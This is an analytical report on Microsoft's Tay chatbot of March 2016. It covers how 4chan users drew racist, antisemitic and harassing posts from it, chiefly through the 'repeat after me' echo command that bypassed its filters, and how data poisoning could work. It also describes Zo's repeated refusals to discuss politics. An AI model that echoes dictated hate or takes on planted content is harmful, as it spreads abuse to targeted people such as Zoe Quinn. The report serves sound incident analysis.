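# Microsoft's Tay chatbot: its failure in March 2016 and what was concluded from it

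## Tay's launch, withdrawal and accidental return, March 2016

Tay was a chatbot, a program that chats with people in text. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about sixteen hours later, after users got it to post racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. A week later it came back online for about fifteen minutes, which Microsoft said was an accident. The company never ran it in public again.

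Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the team behind the search engine Bing. They gave it the persona of a 19-year-old American woman and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft said on Tay's website, as quoted by Snopes, that it chose this age group because they were the main users of mobile chat services in the United States. Users could write to Tay on Twitter, at @TayandYou, and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe.

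Microsoft officially described the project as research into "conversational understanding", but Kati London, the Microsoft researcher who led Tay's development, told BuzzFeed News on launch day that it was "really designed to be entertainment". Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes, commented on selfies and played party games such as Two Truths and a Lie. BuzzFeed's reporter had tried it for a week before the launch and found it amusing and often incoherent. London also said that Tay "definitely has positions on things". When the reporter tested this by asking whether one should kill Hitler as a baby, Tay answered "Of course".

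### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft never published a technical account of Tay and disclosed little about its training data, the text from which developers build a chatbot's replies before its release. Microsoft wrote on the About page of Tay's website, which Gizmodo's *Microsoft's New AI Chatbot Speaks Like a Teen* quoted at the launch, that it had made Tay from "relevant public data" and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft had anonymised the public data, which was the main source, and the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered" it. The company did not identify this data any further and would not tell BuzzFeed News who the comedians were. Outsiders therefore could not check the text for errors or bias, as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) later complained.

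Tay also had filters, which are checks that block or replace messages on listed words or topics. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, sources at Microsoft said Tay had filters for vulgarity. New America mentions prepared responses on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold in 2014. The filters evidently had gaps. A public-radio report that WGBH (2016) carried two days after the launch noted that developers usually stop chatbots from repeating words such as "Hitler" or "genocide", and that Tay apparently had no such safeguard. According to Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Microsoft said it had added filters, run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the system under various conditions.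 The company did not publish the results of those studies.

Tay's Twitter profile included the line "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets." Most commentators took this to describe online learning, in which the conversations a system has after release change its later behaviour. They may be right, but the line could also refer to personalisation or to later work by engineers. The longer version on the website continued "so the experience can be more personalized for you", and the privacy terms quoted by Windows Central covered a simple profile of each user and the storage of anonymised conversations for up to a year "to help improve the service". A chatbot can keep a profile of one user without changing its replies to anybody else, and engineers can use stored conversations months later to build a new version. Neither practice would change Tay's replies to strangers within an afternoon.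 When BuzzFeed News asked London how Tay improved, she called it "part of the special sauce".

The difference affects how much damage a hostile user could do. Data poisoning means deliberately adding harmful examples to the material a system learns from. If Tay learned online from everyone who wrote to it, anyone with a Twitter account could try to poison it just by chatting. If Tay only kept profiles, a hostile user would mostly have spoiled their own conversations.

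### XiaoIce

Tay had a successful predecessor in XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl that Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. People there used it for company as much as for amusement. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, reports that XiaoIce had 20 million registered users in 2016, mainly on the social platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave a higher figure of about 40 million people, quoted in a Santa Clara University comparison of the two bots. The two figures may count different things, but XiaoIce was a very large deployment by either one, and it had run for almost two years without a comparable scandal.

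XiaoIce worked largely by retrieval. Its developers assumed that most small talk follows recurring patterns, so usable replies to a remark about the weather, for example, already exist in conversations recorded online. The system stored such exchanges, searched them when a message came in and ranked the candidate replies. Its team claimed that the stored scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations. A neural network composed other replies on the spot. In a 2018 paper that Bishop quotes, the developers wrote that they had carefully cleaned the databases behind both methods and used hand-written responses to keep XiaoIce from giving offence. That paper appeared two years after Tay, so it is weak evidence of XiaoIce's safeguards in early 2016 and even weaker evidence of what Tay inherited.

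Neff and Nagy say Tay was based on XiaoIce's technology. After XiaoIce succeeded in China, Lee wondered whether such a bot would be as captivating in a very different culture, and Microsoft built one for young Americans to find out. XiaoIce ran on Chinese networks that Neff and Nagy call less public, in a country that restricts speech more tightly. Tay ran on Twitter, which was open to everyone and already had a well-known harassment problem.

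### 23 and 24 March

The clock times for Tay's one full day online come mainly from two amateur records: *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet culture, and Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog whose author searched through tweets and message-board threads in the days after the shutdown. The blog does not give a time zone. Both sources give a time for the first thread about Tay on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The blog's time is 11:00 am and Know Your Meme's is "around 2 pm", which agree if the first is Pacific time and the second is Eastern. The times below assume this.

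Tay's first tweet, "hellooooooo world!!!" with a globe in place of an "o", went out at 8:14 am. That was almost certainly Eastern time, since Tay was shut down sixteen hours later, around midnight. Early traffic was heavy and harmless. Gizmodo's writer already counted nearly 4,000 replies and complained only that they were terrible.

The /pol/ thread appeared at 2 pm Eastern (11 am Pacific). Its readers, who provoke people and companies for fun, began sending Tay messages about Hitler and about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game world, and posting screenshots of the answers. Sources disagree about how quickly this worked. According to Know Your Meme, Tay picked up the board's themes and raised them with people who had not mentioned them. Exploring Possibility Space found that several hours of more or less random trolling got laughs but did no lasting damage.

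At about 7:50 pm Eastern (4:50 pm Pacific), a Twitter user happened on the echo command, "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever text the user supplied. Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that the command worked. Tay had been online for more than eleven and a half hours by then, and Microsoft took it offline about four hours later. Many of the posts that made the news came from the echo command, but not all of them did. It is hard to establish exactly when Tay's output became offensive, because Microsoft deleted many of the original posts and the screenshots of them came largely from the people who had provoked them.

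When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up and added a picture of clapping hands. In another post, it said that Hitler was right and that it hated Jews. At one user's request, Tay repeated a white supremacist slogan that neo-Nazis use as a pledge. It also contradicted itself on feminism. According to a Verge report archived by the AI Incident Database, within fifteen hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now".

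One of Tay's posts used a sexual insult against Zoe Quinn by name. Quinn, a game developer and a main target of Gamergate, had already been harassed for years. She posted a screenshot with the comment "Wow it only took them hours to ruin this bot for me" (Fortune, 2016). Quinn blamed "content-neutral algorithms", meaning software that handles abuse in the same way as any other text. According to New America, Tay's posts also added to the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games.

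Microsoft started deleting Tay's worst tweets, though accounts differ on when. Know Your Meme, relying on a gaming site, reports that the company removed posts and adjusted Tay's behaviour on launch day. The Verge, writing on 24 March, dated the clean-up to that morning, when Tay was already offline. Both accounts could be true of different batches of tweets. Either way, the clean-up was slow, and Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* found many of the offensive posts still up after the shutdown.

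Tay posted its last tweet at about midnight Eastern time (9 pm Pacific on 23 March): "c u soon humans need sleep now so many conversations today thx". Microsoft then took Tay offline, and on 25 March Lee apologised on the company's blog.

Press reports put Tay's output at more than 96,000 tweets, or about a hundred a minute over sixteen hours, which is too many for any team of moderators to have read as they appeared. Neff and Nagy give a total of about 93,000 for the account at the end of April 2016. Deletions may explain the lower figure, although the account had also posted several thousand more tweets by then.

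### The return of 30 March

Those extra tweets came in a single burst that began shortly after midnight Pacific time on 30 March, six days after the shutdown. One described Tay smoking cannabis in front of the police. Another, recorded by Know Your Meme, was a photograph of the actor Jim Carrey at a computer, with a caption in which Tay called itself the lamest piece of technology. Most of the tweets repeated the sentence "You are too fast, please take a rest", several times a second. This looks like a stock reply to users who write too often. The tweets also tagged Tay's own account, so the bot may have been triggering its own replies, but Microsoft did not explain the fault.

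The tags also put the messages in the feeds of Tay's roughly 200,000 followers. Tay sent more than 4,200 tweets in about fifteen minutes, nearly three times its average rate on 23 March. Microsoft then took the bot down a second time and made the account private.

Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft told CNBC it had accidentally put Tay back online during testing. For a few hours, another theory circulated that someone had broken into the account. The Loop's *Microsoft's troubled AI chatbot briefly hacked this morning, then shut down* (2016) quoted a blogger who believed this because the new tweets differed from the old ones in style and structure. A malfunction during a test would explain that difference just as well, and there was no other evidence for the theory.

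According to Microsoft, Tay's return on 30 March was accidental. Five days earlier, Lee had promised to keep Tay offline until the company was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent", as quoted in a Washington Post report archived by the AI Incident Database. Some of the later academic literature gets this episode wrong. Bishop, for example, writes that Microsoft released a "patched" version of Tay on 30 March, which then fell back into the same behaviour. But Tay behaved differently that day, posting a spam loop with a cannabis joke in it, so the episode cannot count as a failed test of any repairs Microsoft had made to stop the racist posts.

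## Why Tay posted offensive messages: three explanations

Outsiders have given three explanations for what Tay posted on 23 March. Most press reports said that users taught it to be racist. Two bloggers replied that users had dictated the worst posts word for word and that learning had nothing to do with them. Another blogger blamed the training data, which he thought was toxic before anyone outside Microsoft talked to Tay. More than one explanation can be right, because Tay's tens of thousands of tweets may have had different causes.

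### Users taught it

According to the usual press account, Tay learned from users as it talked to them, so the abuse they sent it appeared in its replies to other people. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay began to produce hostile tweets of its own "based on what it learned". BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed hate speech until it began to "regurgitate" it unprompted. Roman Yampolskiy, who headed a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, told TechRepublic that this was to be expected of a system that learns from its users, since "it will become a reflection of their behavior". Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, compared Tay to a parrot that picks up bad words in a seedy bar. The research organisation MITRE later catalogued the case as data poisoning, a category that applies only if this explanation is right.

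The best evidence for this explanation is Microsoft's own statement, quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). The company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". It added that these responses reflected the conversations some people were having with the bot.

The damage such learning can do depends on how much text a bot already has on a topic. A hypothetical bot, far simpler than any real one, might store replies by topic and answer with one picked at random from the relevant topic. If it has 20 replies on an obscure topic and adversarial users, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, add 30 more, it will give a planted reply 60 percent of the time. On a popular topic with 100,000 stored replies, it would give one of the same 30 only 0.03 percent of the time, or about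 once in 3,300 answers.

If Tay worked at all like this, a few dozen people could have taken over its answers on a rare subject in an afternoon without changing its small talk about music. Carefully cleaning the training data could even have made Tay more vulnerable. If Microsoft had removed every mention of Hitler, the messages from 4chan would have been nearly all the material Tay had about him.

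Users have corrupted other bots in this way. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot became racist a day or two after its activation. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later, the bot still made occasional racist remarks. NDTV recalled Bot or Not?, a 2014 game by Anthony Garvan in which players guessed whether they were talking to a person or a program. The program learned from earlier conversations and started to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit.

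In Tay's case, the press reports do not trace any phrase from the user who planted it to a later, unrelated conversation. In an apparent example from Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the 9/11 attacks, and Tay soon asserted the same. But Lifehacker Australia printed what appears to be the same tweet, which is addressed to a particular user and begins with "Okay…", so it reads like agreement with a message Tay had just received. A bot can agree by reusing words from that message, without storing anything for later.

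The press account also has less academic support than it appears to. Neff and Nagy write that Tay's learning algorithms quickly replicated the worst racism and sexism of Twitter. But they studied how users talked about the bot, and they say they did not set out to explain how or why Tay became antisocial.

### Users dictated to it

Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), called the explanation that Tay had learned to be offensive false. He described how users used Tay's echo command. A user wrote "repeat after me", and Tay answered that it would do its best. The user then sent an offensive sentence, and Tay posted it under its own name. The user shared a screenshot of only that last post, so that it looked like Tay's own opinion. Ottenheimer likened this to recording your own voice, playing it back and claiming that the tape recorder is alive.

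Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He presumably meant the objectionable tweets among them, since at its average rate Tay would have posted only about 25,000 tweets of any kind between the discovery of the echo command and the shutdown. He published only a small sample, which he called non-random, so nobody can check the proportion. He also cited The Verge as reaching the same conclusion, but its claim was weaker. After searching Tay's tweets, The Verge attributed "many of the bot's nastiest utterances" to copying and listed others that nobody had dictated.

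Still, several reporters found the same pattern, and two years later Metz and Collins, in *To give AI the gift of gab*, attributed Tay's offensive posts largely to "a simple design flaw", namely that Microsoft had programmed it to repeat what people said to it. An exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced shows why the "repeat after me" command was useful to trolls. When a user tried to draw an antisemitic remark out of Tay, it answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then switched to "repeat after me" and got the remark. Whatever check stopped Tay's ordinary reply evidently did not cover text that it echoed.

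In Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, tried to work out where the "repeat after me" command came from. He thought it was a rule-based reply, one that a programmer fixes in advance for messages that match a pattern, because the phrase is an order and software built for small talk does not handle orders well. He guessed that engineers had added the rule early on so that they could feed Tay text and see what it did with the input.

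A reader then told Thomas that chatroom bots of the late 1990s had a similar feature. Those bots used AIML, a language in which a programmer writes message patterns and the response the bot should return when a message matches each one. The best-known AIML bot is ALICE, whose rules are free to copy. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas reported that a set of rules derived from a 2001 version of ALICE had entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used the ALICE library or a similar one, and that the echo command was left over from it. He thought the root cause was poor software testing, because a competent check of the rules would have caught the command before release.

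Thomas's own evidence fits the ALICE part of this badly. In the rules he found, "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, does not produce an echo. The bot complains about word games instead, and the public version of ALICE that Thomas tried answered with three dots. Only "repeat this" made it echo. Any programmer could also have written an echo rule from scratch in a few minutes. The command may not have been a leftover either. BuzzFeed News describes it as a game, and The Next Web (2016) reported at the launch that Tay played games on command. If Microsoft meant the echo to be a game, the mistake was running it without an adequate filter, not forgetting to delete it. Wherever the command came from, users dictated posts to Tay with it.

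Thomas also changed his mind on a more important point than ALICE. Exploring Possibility Space at first stated that dictated text entered Tay's language system and became available for later conversations, and that further trolling reinforced it. At 5:25 pm the same day, Thomas added that he now thought this was wrong, because he had looked for dictated text in Tay's later posts and found none. The press account depends on the withdrawn claim, at least in BuzzFeed News's version, in which trolls used the repeating game to make Tay learn hate speech. A few hours of searching by one person cannot rule out that Tay learned this way, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

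### It was toxic before release

In *TayAndYou*, Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, argued that the training data was already poisonous and that Tay may not have used online learning at all. He found that one of Tay's witty replies duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He wrote that most of the replies that drew attention, whether clever or offensive, would probably turn out to be near-exact repeats of old text. Users could not have taught Tay such replies on 23 March. The witty reply was the only duplicate he described, so it shows that Tay copied old tweets but doesn't establish how many of them were hateful.

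Merity guessed that Tay ran on a recurrent neural network, which composes a reply word by word and can reproduce its training text if it has fitted that text too closely. A system like XiaoIce, which mostly looked up stored replies, copies them routinely. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how XiaoIce does this.

Microsoft collected pairs of messages and replies from social networks, forums and news comments. Software discarded pairs that did not suit XiaoIce's persona or contained inappropriate content, personal information or spelling mistakes. For each new message, XiaoIce searched the remaining pairs by keyword and by meaning, and retrieved up to 400 candidate replies. A neural network composed up to 20 more, and a separate store of sentences from lectures and news articles supplied others. A ranking program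 scored all the candidates on how well they fitted the message, the conversation so far and the persona. For candidates from the stored pairs, it also scored how closely the old message matched the new one. XiaoIce then picked at random among the candidates that scored above a threshold.

In a design like this, one hateful pair that gets past the cleaning can supply a reply as soon as somebody asks a similar question. None of the scores measures whether a reply is true. Trolls would expose such a fault quickly without teaching the bot anything, because they ask about Hitler far more often than other people do.

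Nobody outside Microsoft has confirmed that Tay worked this way. Neff and Nagy say that it too stored, searched and ranked replies. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, called it "a search engine". Users could still have taught Tay if it retrieved replies from its own past conversations and added new ones within hours. By 2018, XiaoIce took 70 percent of its responses from its own past conversations, according to Zhou and colleagues.

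*Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) lends Merity some support with a reporter's account of talking to Tay on launch day. The reporter joined a thread with Tay and mentioned that it had failed to choose between the singers Katy Perry and Taylor Swift. Tay replied with a crude line accusing Swift of rape. The reporter had done little to provoke this and blamed a training set full of nasty tweets, but gave no source for what the set contained.

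### Posts that nobody dictated

Dictation explains only some of Tay's offensive posts, as Business Insider and The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) both reported. In the example that most reports gave, a user asked at the end of a long and fairly banal conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found a cached copy of the thread and confirmed that the user had not written "repeat after me" before the reply.

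Merity thought the tweet looked as if software had assembled it from a large body of text. People had argued online about Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism for years before Tay existed, and the program seems to have attached the usual associations to the wrong man. That fits the training-data explanation well, but it doesn't rule out teaching, because 4chan users had been sending Tay messages about Hitler that day. An old tweet with similar wording would have helped decide between the two explanations, but Merity did not produce one.

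Tay's answer about the Holocaust, which New America quotes as "It was made up", is ambiguous in another way. The post answers a question instead of repeating the user's words, which rules out dictation. But the answer does not mention the Holocaust, so it could be a stock phrase that somebody once wrote about a celebrity rumour and that Tay matched to a question of the same form. In that case, Tay could have posted it even if no user had denied the Holocaust and the training data contained no Holocaust denial.

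Tay's replies about Caitlyn Jenner, an American celebrity who had come out as a transgender woman in 2015, point more clearly to stored text. The Verge reported that users who sent Tay Jenner's former name got anything from warm praise to a denial that she was a real woman, and that nobody had dictated either reply. A random choice among stored replies would produce such contradictions, since both opinions were already common on Twitter. A successful campaign to teach Tay one opinion should have shifted its replies toward that opinion.

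Some of the offensive posts came from a photo game and can be explained without any of the three explanations. In the game, Tay circled a face in a photograph and put a message over it. Users sent it a picture of Hitler. Merity noted that the game had only a small number of messages, so a user could easily find one that became offensive when paired with a particular face.

### The hour of each post and the fixed replies

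The timing of the posts could distinguish the explanations, because each predicts a different pattern. If users taught Tay, offensive replies that nobody had dictated should have become more common during the day and reached people who had not raised the subject. If the training data was toxic, Tay would have written such replies from the first hour, whenever somebody asked a question that prompted them. If users dictated the posts, few offensive ones should have appeared before 4:50 pm Pacific time, when a user came across the echo command, and many soon afterwards.

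Thomas's reading of the 4chan threads fits dictation, since he saw no lasting effect from almost six hours of trolling before users there discovered the command. Know Your Meme's claim that Tay brought up the board's themes with uninvolved users would support teaching if somebody could find those tweets with timestamps. The undictated posts do not help much, because press reports date the Gervais reply to 23 March without giving the hour. The earliest use of the command that Thomas found was at 4:50 pm, but somebody may have discovered it sooner without telling 4chan.

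Tay also gave conflicting replies about Gamergate. The Washington Post reported that after many users had tried to win Tay over to the campaign, one of them got the answer "i think i do". Others received nearly identical replies that Gamergate "sux" and that all genders are equal. The newspaper suspected that Microsoft's staff had stepped in during the day. Thomas attributed the nearly identical replies to a rule against trolling but did not say when Microsoft had added it. The two tweets the newspaper printed are dated 23 March but show no time, so their order is uncertain.

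Either way, programmers had set Tay's answer on this subject in advance, as they had its responses about Eric Garner. Users could not change such answers by talking to Tay while the rule applied. These prepared answers also make it more plausible that the echo command was another hand-written rule, as Thomas thought. The Garner responses suggest that Microsoft did not trust Tay's ordinary replies on at least some sensitive subjects.

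This evidence suggests that users dictated many of the worst posts, including at least one of the calls for genocide. Old text in the training data is the most likely source of the others, because it explains Tay's contradictions and doesn't require Tay to have learned quickly. The explanation most newspapers gave, that Tay learned from its users, has the least direct evidence, apart from Microsoft's remark about what happened "as it learns".

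### Records that would decide the matter

The evidence for these judgements is poor because many of the tweets are gone, and many of the surviving screenshots show tweets that trolls had taken out of their threads. Thomas wrote that he had no access to Tay's code or test results and might be wrong. Ottenheimer nevertheless presented Thomas's posts as "scientific proof".

A complete archive of Tay's tweets, with their times and the messages they answered, would mostly settle where the offensive posts came from. A researcher could search for the wording of each offensive post in the message just before it, in what other users had sent Tay earlier that day, and in tweets from before the launch. A match in the preceding message would show that a user had dictated the post. Wording that first appeared in other users' messages that day would suggest that Tay had learned it from them, and a match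 in older tweets would point to the training data. At least part of such an archive once existed. Mathur, Stavrakas and Singh (2016), in *Intelligence analysis of Tay Twitter bot*, analysed tweets both by Tay and at Tay, but they used them to devise a score for chatbot intelligence and did not look for the origin of the offensive posts.

Microsoft could answer the remaining questions from its own files, if it kept them. Engineers could compare Tay's stored replies and language model at launch with those at the shutdown to see whether it had learned anything from users. They could also ask the launch version the questions about Gervais and the Holocaust many times. If it gave the same answers, Tay had not learned them from Twitter users. The history of the rule files would show who wrote the echo command, and whether it was a leftover or a game.

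## Who was held responsible, and how Microsoft answered

On 24 March, the day after the launch, Microsoft blamed Tay's users. A spokesperson described "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" in an email that eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* dates to that day. The statement, as WGBH quotes it, contained no apology and no explanation of what the commenting skills were. Microsoft also declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm.

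### Lee's apology

Peter Lee went further the next day in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets, admitted "a critical oversight" and took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". But he still traced the tweets to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft accepted responsibility for failing to predict an attack, but did not concede that Tay might have been unfit for release even without one. Lee also defended the choice of Twitter as the logical place to reach a large number of users.

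He did not say what the oversight was, as Vanian (2016) pointed out the same day in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The singular "vulnerability" fits the echo command better than it fits online learning, but that is a guess based on one word. An attack also doesn't explain the reply about Ricky Gervais, which came at the end of a banal conversation. And "coordinated" is a strong word for what happened on 4chan, where people swapped instructions and screenshots without much of a plan.

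Lee also defended testing Tay in public. He wrote that after the internal tests, his team expected to learn more once many more people talked to the bot. He argued that developers cannot predict every way people will misuse such a system, so they have to learn from mistakes. To do AI well, he wrote, they must try it repeatedly with many people, "often in public forums". He added that they should do so with great caution and without offending anyone.

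He was probably right that no laboratory study can reproduce what thousands of hostile strangers will think of. But that doesn't explain why the first large trial had to be open to everybody, with every reply public. Microsoft could have admitted a few thousand users at first, or started on Kik alone, where a bad reply would have reached only the people in the conversation.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse

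Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted by name, wrote on 24 March that engineers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. Caroline Sinders, a researcher who tested and designed chatbot software, made the argument at more length the same day in *Microsoft’s Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (Sinders, 2016). She wrote that it is "a design flaw" if users can teach a bot to be racist. People look for the breaking point of any machine, she argued, just as players run into the walls of a video game to find glitches, and designers have to plan for that, especially on Twitter, which has a history of harassment of women.

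Her main evidence was that Microsoft had prepared careful responses about Eric Garner but, she said, none about domestic violence, rape or Gamergate. The Gamergate example is doubtful because Tay had stock replies against the campaign, though Microsoft may have added those during the day. The Garner responses are enough to support her argument, because they show that Microsoft had started to list risky subjects and stopped too early.

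Fortune cited a precedent from 2015, when Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot, built to retweet messages from fans, to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Azeem Azhar told Business Insider, in *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, that such pranks went back nearly two decades, to a write-in campaign for a joke candidate in an online magazine poll.

Other critics thought the people most likely to foresee the abuse had been missing from the team or had been ignored. Leigh Alexander argued in the Guardian that women who work online could have predicted it. The University of Oxford's *Alexa, Does AI Have Gender?* reports that Gina Neff later made the same point in a talk, saying that any woman with a public voice knew Twitter was not safe for her. Neither critic had inside knowledge of how the team made its decisions, and a woman, Kati London, led Tay's development.

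Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, turned the complaint into a general duty for developers of learning software, their term for any system with online learning. They argue that ordinary software stays the same after its release, so when a user reports an error, somebody understands the code well enough to trace the cause and fix it. Nobody understands learning software that well, because it keeps changing. Its developers therefore cannot know what it will do, so they should expect it to surprise them and cannot plead ignorance when it does.

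The paper concludes from this that developers have an additional burden of care. They should control the environment in which a system first learns, test it for longer than other software, and be candid about what they do not know. Its release should also require approval from something like the ethics boards that review university experiments on people. Miller and colleagues think such a board would probably have objected to Tay.

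The critics' argument assumes that Tay was learning software in their sense, and there is little evidence that it was. If users dictated most of the worst posts, the fault lay in a fixed rule that a tester could have found by typing "repeat after me". Microsoft would then have failed in its ordinary duty to test its product, and the critics could condemn it without appealing to a special duty.

### Could people have checked every post?

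Miller and colleagues also claim that human monitoring during the first 24 hours would have kept all of the offensive behaviour from the public. Reviewers would have had to approve each tweet before it went out. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so at ten seconds per tweet Microsoft would have needed about 17 reviewers working at once, and more at busy hours. Reviewing all sixteen hours of tweets would have taken about 267 hours of work, which Microsoft could easily have paid for.

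Reviewers could still have missed some offensive posts, so the claim that nothing would have got through is too strong. Tired reviewers make mistakes, and one screenshot is enough for a headline. Some of Tay's posts were also offensive only in context. "It was made up" looks harmless until the reviewer opens the thread and sees that the question was about the Holocaust, and ten seconds leaves little time to check.

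Noticing the offensive tweets would have taken far fewer people than preventing them. If one tweet in a hundred was offensive after the echo command appeared on 4chan, one employee reading six random tweets a minute would have found one after about 17 minutes on average. Microsoft took Tay offline about four hours after the command appeared there. It has never said whether it was reacting to the tweets or to the outcry about them, a question Miller and colleagues raise.

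A safeguard that takes less work is to review only what a bot keeps. Lauren Kunze, head of the chatbot company Pandorabots, described this in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Her company's bots can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor must approve anything they retain for use with all users. Kunze said that 4chan users had organised several attempts to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku and failed. This review protects against users teaching a bot what to say to others, but it would not have stopped Tay from echoing a user's sentence or repeating a hateful line from its training data.

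### How the press and the public saw it

Many headlines blamed the internet. The Verge wrote that Twitter had taught the bot its behavior, The Washington Post wrote that trolls had corrupted it, and Reason magazine ran Walker's *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (2016). Others blamed Microsoft. MIT Technology Review asked why the company had "accidentally unleashed" the bot and promised to explain how Microsoft could have avoided this, and the Daily Dot wrote of "Microsoft's racist robot and the problem with AI development".

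Headlines did not always match the articles under them. The news site Fusion's headline blamed 4chan and 8chan for making the bot racist, but its reporter, whom Neff and Nagy quote, concluded that "this is on Microsoft too". In *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, Scherer (2016) thought the press had focused overwhelmingly on the users, but he conceded that most of the stories he listed also said or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen what happened.

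An essay in Prospect called Tay "a troll magnet" and compared corrupting it to teaching somebody else's parrot to swear. The essayist guessed that most of the trolls had no political motive. That may be true of many, but the insult to Quinn and the neo-Nazi pledge suggest that some had specific targets they wanted to hurt.

Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users interpreted the affair. They searched for tweets with the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou and #tay from 23 March to 6 April 2016 and selected 1,000, each by a different user, that referred to Tay's actions or personality. They read these for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate notes to find blind spots.

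Neff and Nagy found two broad reactions. Some users treated Tay as a victim, a naive creature that people had spoiled. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, and that a child whose village is Twitter turns out a vulgar, racist troll. Another asked why Microsoft should apologise for holding up a mirror. Other users treated Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet and Ultron, the murderous machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. They do not report how many tweets fell under each theme, so their study does not show which view was more common.

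Seeing Tay as a mirror blames humanity and seeing it as a monster blames technology, so neither theme has much to do with the decisions Microsoft made. Neff and Nagy find both accounts unsatisfying. They propose "symbiotic agency", meaning that Tay's behaviour came from its designers, its software and its users together, and that none of these can explain it alone. They point to XiaoIce's better record in China.

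This is hard to dispute as an account of causes, but it is less useful for assigning blame, because parties who jointly cause a harm can differ greatly in how easily they could have prevented it. Only Microsoft could test the echo command before the launch, choose the platform and switch the bot off. New America also uses the mirror comparison, but adds that somebody makes a mirror and that how it is made shapes what people see in it.

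### Who would be liable

Matt Scherer, who was about to publish an article on AI regulation, raised the legal question on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He doubted that Quinn or Gervais would sue over Tay's tweets, but asked what would happen when a system used for more serious work learned harmful behavior from the people it dealt with.

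Scherer saw reasons for leniency toward designers. Nobody can program all the rules of politeness in advance, since they vary with culture and situation. A limit that keeps a system from learning bad things may also keep it from learning good ones. But he thought it would often be worse to hold users liable. A system may learn a harmful behavior from thousands of small contributions that nobody can trace, and some contributors may not know that a machine is learning from them. He therefore expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems against corruption, but expected that duty to be hard to enforce because companies can keep the workings of an AI system secret and build its parts in different places.

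The difficulty of tracing a lesson to its teacher disappears for the posts that users dictated.

### Zo

In December 2016, nine months after Tay, Microsoft released another English-language chatbot, Zo, on Kik. Microsoft said that Zo used the same technology as XiaoIce and learned from human interactions, but had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". By its own account, the company was still building bots that learned from users. It had changed where it first released the bot and what the bot would talk about.

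Zo refused to discuss politics. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that when a reporter asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo answered that politics was not a subject for casual discussion. It also refused to talk about Brexit and Black Lives Matter. After four refusals, the reporter asked what it did want to talk about, and Zo proposed discussing who invented the first pickle.

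Zo's restrictions did not always work. In July 2017 it called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, in answer to a question about healthcare. Microsoft said that such replies were rare, that it had taken action to eliminate them, and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo shared its underlying technology with Tay and that its personality came from public conversations and some private chats. A bot of Tay's kind could evidently produce offensive messages without an attack.

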